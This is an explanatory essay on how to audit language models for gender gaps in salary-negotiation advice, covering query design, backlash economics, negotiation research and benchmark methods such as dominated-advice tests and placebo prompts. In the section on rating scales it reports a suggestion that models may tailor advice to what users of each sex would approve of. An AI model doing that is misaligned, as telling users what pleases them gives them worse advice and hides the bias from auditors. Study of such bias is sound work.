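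Results for one model apply only to the version the auditor tested. The average salary advised to candidates rose by $34,028 between the oldest and newest versions Geiger and colleagues tested, while wages in the information industry rose by about 2%. Born and colleagues recorded the exact model identifiers, access dates and settings so others can tell which system produced each answer.

A model update during data collection can also create a false gap. If an auditor asks all the questions about men on Monday and all those about women on Tuesday, and the company updates the model overnight, the effect of the update will look like an effect of gender. She should mix the two groups in random order and finish quickly. Geiger and colleagues collected all their answers within 24 hours. Repeating a small set of prompts every month would show whether the gap has changed.

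Temperature changes what the audit measures. Suppose a model chooses between $135,000 and $140,000, and picks the higher figure 51% of the time for a man and 49% of the time for a woman. The average gap is $100. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so the gap becomes $5,000. If the probabilities were 90% and 60%, the average gap would be $1,500, but at zero both candidates would get $140,000. Auditors should therefore use the temperature that users get, if they can find out what it is. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing cites research in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

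Most auditors use the programming interface, where they control the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. A consumer app adds its own instructions, may include the user's past conversations, and can switch to another model when the user reaches a limit. Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how much this surrounding software can matter. The benchmark tested 17 models on computer tasks under six sets of instructions and tools. Four of the 16 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were clearly separated under the published margins of error, but none were once Messing allowed for differences in the surrounding software.

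An auditor could check whether her results apply to an app by entering a random selection of her prompts there, using a new account for each. A few hundred conversations would show whether the app gives very different advice, though they would not measure a $1,000 gap precisely.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries

Repeating the same question soon stops being worthwhile. With a fixed number of calls on the multiple-choice exam, Messing found that asking each question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spreading the calls over more questions and then over more wordings.

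The best division of queries depends on how much the gap varies across templates, names and occupations, which an auditor can estimate from a small pilot. Qiu's pilots used 15 questions to predict how much more the score would vary with ten templates than with 100. The typical predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52, though individual pilots were wrong by up to 16%. A pilot also shows which prompts produce the most variable answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends dividing the remaining queries in proportion to each question's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is twice as large for a lawyer's salary as for a clerk's, the lawyer's prompt should get twice as many queries.

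A simple rule is to ask about both groups equally often, repeat each template only until the chance error in its gap is about as large as the variation between templates, and use the remaining queries for new templates, names and occupations. In the worked example, this takes 50 pairs of answers per template, because $15,000 × √(2/50) = $3,000. After that, even unlimited repeats of the same templates would reduce the total error by only 29%.

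## When the best advice may itself differ between groups

The gap an auditor measures between groups can have two sources, however many queries she runs. The best ask may differ between a man and an otherwise identical woman, or the model may misjudge one of them more than the other. To separate the two, one can write each group's average recommendation as the best ask, B, plus an error, e, which is positive if the model recommends too much and negative if too little.

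A(he) = B(he) + e(he)

A(she) = B(she) + e(she)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

group gap = [B(he) − B(she)] + [e(he) − e(she)]

An audit measures only the total difference in advice. Suppose a model advises a man to ask for $130,000 and an otherwise identical woman to ask for $120,000. At least three different underlying situations would produce this $10,000 gap, and the audit can't show which one holds.

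| Hidden truth | His best ask | Her best ask | Error in his advice | Error in her advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both should ask for the higher figure | $130,000 | $130,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Both should ask for the lower figure | $120,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Each should ask for a different figure | $130,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the auditor assumes that the best ask is the same for both twins, the whole $10,000 gap is a difference in errors, so the model must have misadvised at least one of them. The auditor cannot tell which one from the gap alone. If the right figure for both were $125,000, the model would have misadvised both.

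If the best salary to ask for may differ between a man and a woman, even a gap of zero in the model's advice proves little. Suppose his best ask is $130,000 and hers is $120,000. A model that tells both to ask for $125,000 passes the audit, but this is $5,000 too low for him and $5,000 too high for her. An auditor who cannot show that the best asks are equal may still be able to put a limit on the difference. If the auditor has good grounds to think that they differ by no more than $3,000 in either direction, a $10,000 gap in the advice means that the model's errors differ by between $7,000 and $13,000.

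### How backlash could lower a woman's best ask

The main reason to think that the best salary request differs between men and women is backlash, meaning that employers punish the same request more when a woman makes it. In a purely illustrative example, an employer offers a candidate $100,000, and her best alternative is worth $80,000. She can ask for x dollars more, and the employer either agrees or withdraws the offer. The chance that she keeps the offer falls by 1/K for every extra dollar she requests, so a smaller K means a harsher employer.

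average result = 80,000 + (20,000 + x) × (1 − x/K)

The candidate gets $80,000 in any case, and another $20,000 + x if the employer agrees to a request for $100,000 + x. The average result is highest when x = (K − 20,000)/2. If K is 80,000 for a man and 60,000 for a woman, x is 30,000 for him and 20,000 for her, so he should ask for $130,000 and she should ask for $120,000.

| Request | Man keeps the offer | Man's average result | Woman keeps the offer | Woman's average result |
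|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 |
| $120,000 | 75% | $110,000 | 67% | $106,667 |
| $130,000 | 62.5% | $111,250 | 50% | $105,000 |
| $150,000 | 37.5% | $106,250 | 17% | $91,667 |

Even with perfect advice, the woman ends up $4,583 worse off than the man on average. The employer causes that loss, so no adviser can remove it by suggesting a better salary figure.

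Bad advice costs each twin much less than the gap between their recommended salaries. If the model gave each twin the other's best ask, both asks would be wrong by $10,000, but he would lose $1,250 on average and she would lose $1,667. The losses are small because, near the best ask, the benefit of a higher salary and the higher risk almost cancel out. The loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

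Employers often refuse a request for higher pay without withdrawing the offer, but the request may still hurt the new employee later if it makes their manager like them less. In *A model of when to negotiate*, Bowles and Babcock include this delayed harm in a two-period model. They argue that women's reluctance to negotiate is a rational response to their incentives, and that it looks like a mistake only if one counts just the immediate pay.

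### Evidence that employers punish women for asking

*Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations* (Bowles, Babcock and Lai, 2007) reports three experiments in which people judged a job candidate. Some saw the candidate ask for more pay, and others saw the same candidate make no request.

In the first experiment, 119 students played a bank manager hiring a summer intern, and read a résumé and interview notes. The second experiment's results come from 236 adults who read interview transcripts, and the third's from 247 who watched videos of actors reading the same script. In both, the candidate already had an offer and asked for pay at the top of the salary range, plus a bonus. The table shows average ratings out of seven for how likely the candidate was to be hired in the first experiment, and for participants' willingness to work with the candidate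 in the other two.

| Evaluators | Man, no request | Man, request | Woman, no request | Woman, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students reading notes | 5.94 | 5.26 | 6.19 | 4.63 |
| Adults reading transcripts | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.94 | 2.80 |
| Men watching videos | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.85 | 3.43 |
| Women watching videos | 4.49 | 3.09 | 4.53 | 3.68 |

Asking lowered the students' rating of the woman by 1.56 points and of the man by 0.68. Adults who read transcripts significantly penalised only the woman, as did men who watched videos. Women who watched videos penalised both sexes. Evaluators thought the woman who asked was less nice and more demanding, but the men and women who watched the videos did not think she was significantly less competent.

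Part of the woman's larger drop comes from a higher starting point. In the transcripts, the woman and the man who asked scored similarly, at 2.80 and 3.02, but evaluators liked the woman who made no request much better than the man who made none. The best ask depends on the drop rather than the final score, because the drop measures what she loses by asking.

A fourth experiment put 341 participants in the candidate's place and let them choose between the two scripts. Women were less inclined than men to make the request when the manager was a man, but not when the manager was a woman. Women's greater nervousness explained their reluctance with male managers, though they did not consciously expect more backlash than men did.

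These experiments are good evidence that a penalty can exist, but they do not show its size in dollars. A one-point drop on a rating scale does not translate into a chance of losing an offer. The candidates either asked or stayed silent, so the results do not show how the penalty grows with the amount requested, which is what K describes. Making the request in the transcripts more forceful did not widen the difference between the sexes. Bowles and colleagues say they cannot tell whether women, or men, negotiate too much or too little.

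### When asking pays

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2018) tested whether women would gain by negotiating more often. They anonymously paired 292 students as workers and firms in a Stanford laboratory. Each pair had to divide money that both had earned through their performance on a task. The computer suggested a wage, and the worker could accept it or spend three minutes negotiating by text chat. If the talks failed, the worker got the suggested wage, but both sides lost $5. In a second version, workers had to negotiate every time.

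Women who could choose whether to negotiate did so 66% of the time and gained $1.45 on average when they did. But requiring them to negotiate every time raised the share of rounds in which they earned less than the suggested wage from 9% to 33%, without raising the share in which they earned more. When they had a choice, they had avoided the negotiations they would have lost, mostly those in which the suggested wage already matched or exceeded what they had contributed. Men also lost more often when they had to negotiate, in 25% of rounds rather than 14%. A repeat with 398 students in Pittsburgh gave similar results.

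Anonymity ruled out backlash in this experiment, so something else caused the women's losses. The finding is therefore evidence against telling anyone to negotiate every time, not evidence that men and women need different advice. It concerns whether to ask rather than how much to ask for.

Field data are more encouraging. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied more than 110,000 candidates on Hired.com, a recruitment site for well-paid engineering jobs in the United States. Candidates must state the salary they want, and firms then bid the salary at which they would be willing to hire them. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés. Firms' bids to women were 2.2% lower and their final offers 1.4% lower. Once Roussille took the candidates' requests into account, women received no less than men, which is unsurprising because three quarters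 of the bids matched what the candidate had asked for.

That comparison alone can't prove that asking for more causes higher offers, because candidates who ask for more may be better in ways the data don't include. A change to the site provides stronger evidence. In mid-2018, Hired began pre-filling the salary box for software engineers in San Francisco with the median bid that similar candidates had received. Women raised their requests, and the gaps in requests, bids and final offers all fell to zero. Roussille found no sign that women received fewer bids or final offers as a result.

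Among these candidates, the best salary for women to ask for was probably no lower than for men, at least up to the middle of the market. The women had been asking for too little, and Roussille thinks most of them had underestimated what people with their résumés could earn. The result may not apply to women who ask for far more than the median, or where employers don't expect candidates to name a salary. Every candidate on Hired had to name one, and firms saw it before meeting the candidate.

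Roussille estimates that, for both men and women, asking for more starts to reduce the number of bids at about $420,000, over three times the average salary on offer. This does not show that a given candidate could ask for $400,000 without losing bids, because the estimate again compares different candidates, and those who ask for very high salaries may be unusually good.

Roussille considers her results and the laboratory findings complementary. Much of the contrast may come from what people knew. Workers in the laboratory knew what they had contributed and what they would get if they declined to negotiate, so pressure to negotiate gave them nothing useful. Women on Hired lacked information about market salaries, and they did better once they had it. A chatbot can give everyone that information. If it gives women a lower figure instead, it may reinforce the underestimate that the change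 to the site corrected.

### Whether women still ask less

The belief that women don't ask owes much to a study, cited by Bowles and colleagues, in which 57% of men and 7% of women graduating from a professional school had tried to negotiate their first pay offer. Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024), in *Now, Women Do Ask*, surveyed 1,435 students and 1,939 alumni of an American business school and found that women reported negotiating their salaries more often than men. They also reanalysed earlier studies and found that men had reported negotiating more before about 2000, but that the difference then disappeared and later reversed.

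Kray and colleagues cite a 2013–2014 survey of Australian employees in which women asked for more pay as often as men but employers refused them more often. If a refusal leaves the original offer intact, more frequent refusals reduce the expected gain from asking but don't add risk. Women who expect refusals but no punishment therefore have little reason to ask for less.

Employers may make women lower first offers even where women negotiate as often and as successfully as men. *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do* (Tadjfar and Wang, 2025) uses surveys of graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Women negotiated as often as men and won similar percentage increases, but their first offers were worth about 3% less than those of men entering the same occupation at the same employer. Base salaries were equal, and the whole difference came from equity and from signing and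 relocation bonuses.

Tadjfar and Wang explain this with a model in which a few firms discriminate and the rest exploit it. A fair-minded firm that expects its rivals to offer a woman less can offer her less too and still hire her. In an experiment, 480 recruiters guessed what a candidate's first offer would be. Those who saw a woman's name on the résumé guessed 4% less in bonuses and equity than those who saw a man's name on the same résumé. The two groups' guesses about base salary did not differ.

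Weaker alternatives can lower the best ask even without backlash. In the illustrative example, if the man's alternative were worth $70,000 instead of $80,000, his best ask would fall from $130,000 to $125,000, because he would have more to lose. The economist Dan Black described a similar process in a 1995 model, which Onuchic summarises. In the model, some employers refuse to hire black workers or will hire them only for less pay. Black workers therefore expect less from further searching and accept lower wages, so even unprejudiced firms offer them less.

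The MIT results also raise doubts about models' advice on other terms. Born and colleagues found that models ranked equity and relocation assistance higher for men. If employers elsewhere behave like those who hired the MIT graduates, women have more reason than men to negotiate over both.

None of this research estimates the difference in best asks in dollars, and the difference probably varies with the employer, the occupation and the other negotiator. Under the illustrative formula, for best asks to differ by $15,915, the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's salary targets, K would have to be about 48,000 for the woman if it were 80,000 for the man. A request for $130,000 would then leave him with a 62.5% chance of keeping the offer and her with a 38% chance. The experiments on backlash did not measure such a penalty, and Roussille found no extra penalty for women.

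### What an adviser owes the user

Even if research established that women in some market did best by asking for a lower salary than men, people would still disagree about what a model should tell women.

One view is that equally qualified users should get the same advice. If a model knows a woman's name and qualifications, it should suggest the same salary it would suggest to a man with those qualifications. On this view, any gap between groups is a fault, even if the best salary to request differs between them. Geiger and colleagues applied this rule to pronouns. The rule's great practical advantage is that an audit can test it without knowing the best request for any user.

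The usual objection is that unequal advice may be accurate. For example, women may on average value flexible hours more than men do, and a model may have learned this. Born and colleagues reply that such advice would still be statistical discrimination. They add that workplace norms, expected caregiving and the career penalties of different arrangements shape what people say they want, so a model that bases its advice on past preferences may help preserve the conditions that produced them. They cite research by Amen Jalal in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms differed less once the long-term cost in pay was clear.

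This reply is more convincing for parental leave than for salary. A user can tell a model whether she cares about leave, but she doesn't know whether her manager will resent a request for $130,000. Recommending a lower figure because of backlash relies on a prediction about the employer, not about her preferences. That prediction still treats her manager as average, but so does any advice about how employers react.

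On a rival view, an adviser should maximise each user's result. A human negotiation coach who knew that an employer punished assertive women would fail a female client by keeping quiet about it for the sake of equal treatment. Bowles and colleagues warn that the same advice may not be best practice for both sexes. In the illustrative example, equal advice of $130,000 costs the woman $1,667 on average and leaves her with a 50% chance of losing the job.

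But the defence works only if the penalty is real and the model's estimate of its size is correct. The lower figure may instead come from wrong assumptions about facts missing from the prompt. A model that advises millions of women can also affect the market. Where firms match what candidates ask for, as most did on Hired, lower requests lead directly to lower offers, which then become the evidence for later advice. Onuchic notes that some readers take economic theories of statistical discrimination to justify it as unfortunate but efficient. She objects that in many of these theories the outcome is inefficient, and people could escape it by changing their behaviour together. Similarly, advice that is best for each woman individually could leave women as a group worse off.

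An adviser might also try to correct the market by encouraging women to ask for more than men, but women would bear the risk. In another experiment, Exley and colleagues asked 399 people whether they would give up half of a 50-cent bonus to stop a worker from opting out of a negotiation. About 55% paid to make a woman negotiate, compared with 32% for a man. Workers lost money when they could not opt out, so these well-meant interventions cost women twice as much as men.

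A third view is that the adviser should disclose the risk and leave the choice to the user. The model could give everyone the same market range, explain that asking for more brings more money but a greater chance of refusal, and mention that some studies have found harsher reactions to women. Each woman could then weigh the risk against what she has to fall back on. The laboratory results support this approach, because workers who knew the stakes chose well for themselves.

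Warning users about a possible penalty for negotiating also has drawbacks. In the experiment by Bowles and colleagues, nervousness held women back from negotiating, and a warning could make them more nervous, even in a market such as Hired's, where no extra penalty appeared. A model that warned only the users it classified as women would again be treating the sexes differently. It could give everyone the same warning, but most readers of a long answer want a number, and the model would still have to put one number first.

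If a model discloses risks along with its salary figures, the auditor must record both, because the model could give two users the same figure of $125,000 and warn only one that she might lose the offer.

Nobody has yet measured how much the best salary request differs between groups, so nobody can defend a particular gap in a model's advice as best for each user. Some gap may be right in principle for some employers, but that does not explain why the right adjustment should be $1,594 from one model and $15,915 from another.

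### Which group a gap harms

The group with the lower figure is worse off only if both figures are below the best ask, but reports of these audits usually assume that the lower figure is the worse one. In the illustrative example, suppose that the model tells the man to ask for $150,000 and the woman to ask for $110,000. The man gets the more damaging advice, even though his figure is $40,000 higher. His figure is $20,000 too high and costs him $5,000 on average, while hers is $10,000 too low and costs her $1,667.

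But if the lower figure is too low, the harm can last. Born and colleagues point out that percentage raises compound a difference in starting salary. Someone who starts $5,000 lower and receives 3% annual raises earns about $57,000 less over ten years. This calculation assumes that a woman who asked for the extra $5,000 would have got it rather than lost the offer.

When the user is an employer rather than a candidate, a higher opening offer costs the user money and benefits the candidate. In the ChatGPT audit, GPT-4o advised the manager to offer $551 more to a candidate referred to as "she". If that offer was too high for the manager's purposes, the error harmed the manager and helped the woman.

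The rule that an adviser should maximise the user's result is much harder to accept when the best advice differs between groups. If women have weaker alternatives, as Tadjfar and Wang's model implies, an employer could save money by offering them less. A language model that maximised the manager's result would recommend lower offers to women, although US law forbids employers to discriminate in this way. In a separate conversation, it might then advise a woman negotiating with that manager to ask for less because her alternatives are weak. She would be offered less and would also ask for less, even though each user had received profitable advice.

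## What can stand in for a true wage

Nobody observes the best ask, but other facts can partly substitute for it, such as what a car cost the dealer or what pay range an employer has advertised. Using each one requires an assumption that the matched comparison does not need.

### A dealer's cost as a fixed point

Car buyers have much the same problem as job candidates, because the price is negotiable and a buyer rarely learns what anyone else paid. Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent 38 testers to bargain at 153 dealerships around Chicago. Two testers went to each dealership, usually a few days apart, and bargained for the same model. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a black woman or a black man. The testers did not know that the study was about discrimination, or that another tester would visit the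 same dealership.

Following a script, the testers waited for the dealer's first offer and countered with the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost for the car. They then raised their bids by a set rule until the dealer accepted or refused to bargain further. The researchers estimated the cost from published price guides, first for the basic car and then for each option.

| Tester | Dealer's profit at first offer | Dealer's profit at final offer |
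|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 |

The differences between black testers and white men are statistically significant, while those between white women and white men are not. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer to the white man was lower than the final offer to his partner. Bargaining took 45 minutes on average.

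The researchers could have found most of this without estimating the dealer's cost, since both testers wanted the same model. The estimate adjusts for differences in options and lets them compare the gap with the dealer's cost and profit. The $1,101 gap between black and white men is only about a tenth of the dealer's cost, but it nearly triples the dealer's profit. If the true cost were $200 higher than estimated, every profit in the table would fall by $200. The gap would stay the same, but the dealer would make four times as much profit from black men as from white men.

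The closest equivalent for a salary is the most the employer would pay. An auditor with the approved budgets for real vacancies could work out how much of the available money each recommendation left unclaimed. Even that would be a weaker standard than the dealer's cost, because a lower price is always better for the buyer, whereas asking for a higher salary can lose the candidate the job.

Offers to testers can also differ from what real customers pay, since customers shop around and don't follow a script. In 1996, Pinelopi Goldberg used a US survey of household spending and found no statistically significant difference between the average prices that white and minority buyers paid for new cars. Salary advice is even further from the final wage than a dealer's offer is from the final price.

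### Salaries that experts propose

Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues had no equivalent of the dealer's cost in their 2012 experiment on pay. They asked 127 biology, chemistry and physics professors at six American universities to assess a student's application for a laboratory manager job. About half the applications had a man's name and the rest a woman's, with everything else identical. Professors who saw the man's name rated the applicant as more competent and proposed a higher starting salary. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Science Faculty’s Subtle Gender Biases Favor Male Students*, male professors proposed an average of $30,521 for the man, and female professors proposed an average of $25,000 for the woman. These are the highest and lowest of four averages, so the difference between them overstates the effect of the name.

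In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a larger, broader sample. Their professors consistently favoured the woman, though by less than the original professors had favoured the man. In the blog post *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, one of the replication's authors gives the total as more than 1,100 professors over three experiments.

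This disagreement is about how professors react to a name, so knowing the correct salary for a laboratory manager would not have settled it. But the two results show a risk in using human experts as the standard for a model's advice. An expert's figure may depend on the candidate's sex, and a different group of experts may lean the other way. An auditor who asks recruiters what salary a candidate should request ought to remove the candidate's name and pronouns first, and ask many recruiters.

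### Advice that is worse for any client

Financial advice resembles salary advice more closely than car prices do, because the best portfolio depends on the client's appetite for risk, which a researcher cannot observe. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, avoided this problem by looking only for advice that would be bad for everyone. They sent undercover men and women, who said they wanted to invest for retirement, to 65 financial advisory firms in Hong Kong and obtained usable data from 463 visits.

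An adviser who recommends only individual risky shares exposes the client to the risk that those particular companies do badly. The client could avoid that risk, without giving up expected return, by buying a basket of shares. Both cautious and adventurous clients would be better off with the basket. Economists call an option dominated when another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The researchers applied the same reasoning to advisers who recommended only Hong Kong securities.

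Financial planning firms advised women to buy only individual risky shares in 36.8% of visits and men in 13.5%. These percentages imply 14 of 38 visits by women and 5 of 37 by men, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Securities firms, which earn most of their money from trading commissions, gave this bad advice more often, but at similar rates to women (42.6%) and men (39.3%).

The researchers also looked at how the recommended products performed over the next three months. They could calculate a return for only 221 visits, of which 27 were to financial planners. The planners' recommendations to men beat the market by 2.97% and their recommendations to women by 0.04%, a difference that could easily be chance. Share prices over three months depend largely on luck, and so does the outcome of a single salary negotiation. A test for dominated advice avoids this problem because it is based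 on the recommendation rather than its outcome.

An audit can also avoid defining the best advice by starting with a plan that is already sound. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to show financial advisers portfolios they claimed to hold. Some of these portfolios were well diversified and had low fees, yet advisers still pushed the auditors towards actively managed funds with higher fees.

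Both designs would work for salaries. Suppose a candidate has a written offer of $120,000 and asks a model what salary to request. An answer of $115,000 is worse than accepting the offer, because the employer has already agreed to pay more. Or suppose a recruiter has told her that $150,000 is available and she plans to ask for it. The auditor can count how often the model advises her to ask for less, and how often it gives the same advice to an otherwise identical man.

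Such tests catch only blatant mistakes. If a model advises a woman to ask for $100,000 and a man to ask for $105,000, neither figure is dominated, since each could be best for some candidate. A model could pass without error and still give one sex worse advice.

### What wage statistics can rule out

Governments publish wage data by occupation. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the average wage and several wage percentiles for each occupation and area. If nine in ten people in an occupation earn less than $190,000, a model's advice that a new graduate ask for $250,000 is probably wrong.

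Finer judgements require the auditor to assume that the candidate resembles the people in the statistics, who include long-serving employees as well as new hires. The auditor also needs to know how the salary candidates request relates to the salary they end up with. If employers usually settle 5% below the first request, a candidate who wants the going rate of $100,000 should ask for about $105,300. An auditor who compared that request directly with the statistics would wrongly call it too high.

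Past discrimination makes it harder to choose a benchmark. Suppose an occupation employs equal numbers of men and women, the men earn $105,000 on average and the women $95,000, and a model recommends exactly these figures. Its advice is perfect if the benchmark is the average for each sex. If the benchmark is the overall average of $100,000, the advice is $5,000 too high for men and $5,000 too low for women. If women would also earn $105,000 without discrimination, the benchmark should be $105,000 for everyone, and the model's only error is to advise women to ask for $10,000 too little. The wage statistics are the same in all three cases, so the verdict depends entirely on what the auditor believes about the pay gap.

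### Bounds from a posted pay range

A posted pay range is more specific, because it comes from the employer the candidate is negotiating with. Suppose a job advertisement gives a range of $110,000 to $150,000. If the range is genuine, a candidate gains nothing by asking for less than $110,000. If the employer also never pays more than $150,000 and dislikes requests for more, the best ask is no higher than $150,000. These limits on the best ask also limit the error in the advice, which is the recommended figure minus the best ask.

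| Recommended ask | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105,000 | −$45,000 | −$5,000 | Too low by at least $5,000 |
| $120,000 | −$30,000 | $10,000 | Could be too low or too high |
| $130,000 | −$20,000 | $20,000 | Could be too low or too high |
| $155,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | Too high by at least $5,000 |

If the model recommends $130,000 to a man and $120,000 to an otherwise identical woman, the range alone can't show who got the worse advice. Assuming both have the same best ask, his figure is closer to it if the best ask is above $125,000, and hers is closer if it is below. A narrower range could show whose advice was worse. If the recruiter says that people with this experience get between $130,000 and $150,000, the woman's advice is $10,000 further off than the man's.

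An auditor with many answers can count those outside the range. Suppose 12% of the answers for women and 4% of those for men are below $110,000, the bottom of the range. Those answers are too low, but some answers inside the range may be too low as well, so the true shares could be much larger. The 8-point difference therefore covers only answers below the range, and the difference in all answers that are too low could be bigger, smaller or reversed.

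Some employers advertise very wide pay ranges, and some will pay a strong candidate more than the advertised maximum, so the maximum is a less reliable check on a model's advice than the minimum. The auditor should keep the range out of the prompt and use it only to score the answers. GPT-4's offers barely differed between groups once the prompt gave the candidate's previous salary, and a posted range would probably have a similar effect.

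### Consistency without a correct figure

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output they don't know. A programmer may not know the sine of 1.3, but she knows it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. If the program gives two different values, at least one is wrong. This method, called metamorphic testing, replaces the correct answer with a rule about how two answers must be related.

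The recommended salary should stay the same if the user lists her qualifications in a different order, or asks for a monthly figure instead of an annual one and multiplies it by 12. It should usually rise if she has a better job to fall back on.

Comparing "he" with "she" is also a metamorphic test, under the rule that sex must not change the figure. People dispute this rule, unlike the one about the order of the qualifications, because employers may react differently to men and women.

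A broken rule also gives a minimum error. If two answers should be equal but differ by D, at least one is wrong by D/2 or more. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, the average ask that GPT-4o recommended to candidates was $34,028 higher than the June 2023 version's. The candidates, the job and the date were the same, so the best ask for each candidate was also the same. At least one version was therefore wrong by an average of $17,014 or more. The older version may have learned from older pay data, but wage growth of about 2% would explain only around $2,000 of the difference.

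By the same reasoning, if pronouns do not affect the best salary to ask for, GPT-4o's $809 gap between "he" and "she" means its advice for one of them is off by at least $405 on average. The difference between versions is therefore much stronger evidence of bad advice than the difference between pronouns, though it does not show which version to trust.

Passing tests in which the answer should stay the same proves little, because a model that told everyone to ask for $100,000 would pass them all. An auditor also needs tests in which the answer should rise, which that model would fail.

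### The cost of inconsistent answers

A noise audit measures how much judgements of the same case vary. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues used the method on insurance underwriters, who set very different premiums for identical customers. With a language model, the auditor simply repeats the prompt in fresh sessions. The result sets a lower limit on the model's error, because of a standard identity:

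average squared error = (average answer − best ask)² + variance of the answers

The auditor can't calculate the first term without knowing the best ask, but that term can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the variance. If the answers have a standard deviation of $12,000, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at least $12,000, even if the average answer is exactly right.

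In the example negotiation from the discussion of backlash, an error costs the candidate the square of the error divided by K, which measures the employer's tolerance. Random variation in the advice with a standard deviation of $12,000 would cost the man an average of 12,000²/80,000, or $1,800. It would cost the woman 12,000²/60,000, or $2,400, because her employer is less tolerant. Equally noisy advice can therefore harm one group more, even when the average advice is perfect for both. A user can reduce the noise by asking in nine separate sessions and averaging the answers, which would cut the standard deviation to $4,000 and the man's average loss to $200.

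Some of the variation between answers is systematic. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, the sum of the effects of voice, pronoun, subject and university explained 40% of the variation in the June 2023 version's answers and 76% in GPT-4 Turbo's. The rest includes chance and anything the sum leaves out, such as a university's reputation in a particular subject. Comparing the repeated answers to each prompt would separate the two.

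### Graduates of Hogwarts

An auditor can also test a model with worthless credentials. Geiger and colleagues included four fictional universities, four "diploma mills" that authorities had closed for fraud, and an invented degree subject called Xyzzy. They combined the candidate's and the employer's prompts and estimated how each one changed the salary advice, compared with prompts that named no university or no subject.

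A degree from Hogwarts, the school for wizards in the Harry Potter books, raised the recommended salary by an average of $1,397 across the four versions. Only six of the 41 real universities raised it more. The increase was $2,502 with the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and $2,191 with GPT-4o, but the degree had no effect with GPT-4 Turbo. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo recommended about $3,500 more for Hogwarts graduates than for graduates of the University of California, San Diego, where the researchers worked. A degree in Xyzzy lowered the recommended salary by $2,030, but 14 of the 17 real subjects lowered it more.

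No employer pays extra for a degree from Hogwarts, so the increase is an error even if we don't know what salary a graduate should request. The mere presence of a university's name is unlikely to explain the increase, because naming 26 of the 41 real universities lowered the figure.

A decrease is harder to judge. A sensible adviser might take the degree for a joke or a lie, and the researchers ask whether the model should refuse to answer, recommend $0 or ask for clarification. GPT-4o lowered its figure by between $3,592 and $4,484 for three of the diploma mills, which looks like good judgement. But it lowered its figure by only $537 for the fourth, Cambridge State University, and the other three versions raised theirs. The researchers suggest that the models confused it with the University of Cambridge.

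Hardly any user claims to have studied at Hogwarts, so the size of this error is a poor guide to the errors in ordinary advice. Placebos could be more useful for judging the size of the gap between men and women. An auditor could write 100 pairs of prompts that differ in something irrelevant, such as whether the candidate prefers tea or coffee, and measure the gap for each pair. If only two of these gaps are larger than the one between "he" and "she", the model reacts to sex more than to most trivial details. If 40 are larger, the model may just be sensitive to any change in the prompt. The user loses the same amount either way, but a developer would need a different remedy.

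### Ratings that give a difference a meaning

Differences in advice about parental leave or equity have no obvious scale. Born and colleagues gave them one by having people rate each item from −10 (breadwinner) to +10 (caregiver). The correlation between these ratings and the gender differences in the models' rankings was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.86). The interval is wide despite the experiment's 80,000 queries because the correlation has only 25 data points, one for each item, so more queries would not narrow it much. Even at the lower end of the interval, the models' advice clearly resembles traditional gender roles.

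The resemblance does not show that the models used those roles. Relocation assistance, equity and a higher salary all concern money, so a scale of how much each item adds to lifetime earnings might fit the models' rankings just as well. An auditor could ask a second group to rate the items on that scale and see which set of ratings predicts the rankings better. Born and colleagues suggest that the models may be tailoring their advice to what users of each sex would approve of, but acknowledge that their design can't establish this. They also note that the link between particular terms and family roles may differ in other countries.

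The raters judged the items, not the advice, so the scale cannot show that anyone received bad advice. Negotiation coaches could judge the advice more directly. An auditor would take pairs of answers, one written for a man and one for a woman, remove every sign of the candidate's sex, and ask coaches which answer would serve the candidate better. If they chose the man's version 60% of the time, women would be getting worse advice by the coaches' standard. But coaches who don't know the candidate's sex can't allow for employers who punish women for asking for more pay. The test therefore works only if the best advice is the same for both sexes, which is disputed.

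### Following users to an actual offer

An experiment with real job seekers could measure the harm directly, and Born and colleagues call for such research. Roussille's evidence from Hired is a useful precedent, but Hired suggested the median bid for similar candidates, and a model's advice may be further from market salaries.

In a direct experiment, job seekers who expect an offer could describe their situation to a model. The researcher would generate the advice twice, once with the user as a woman and once as a man, remove any wording that reveals the stated gender, and show the user one version at random. The researcher would then record what the user asks for, how the employer replies, whether the employer withdraws the offer, and what the user earns a year later.

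If women do better on average with the advice the model gives men, its usual advice to women was costing them money, whereas if they do worse, the usual advice was protecting them. Random assignment makes the two groups of women comparable, so the researcher doesn't need to know the best salary for each woman to request. She does need users to report their results honestly, including those who lost an offer and may not want to answer a survey about it.

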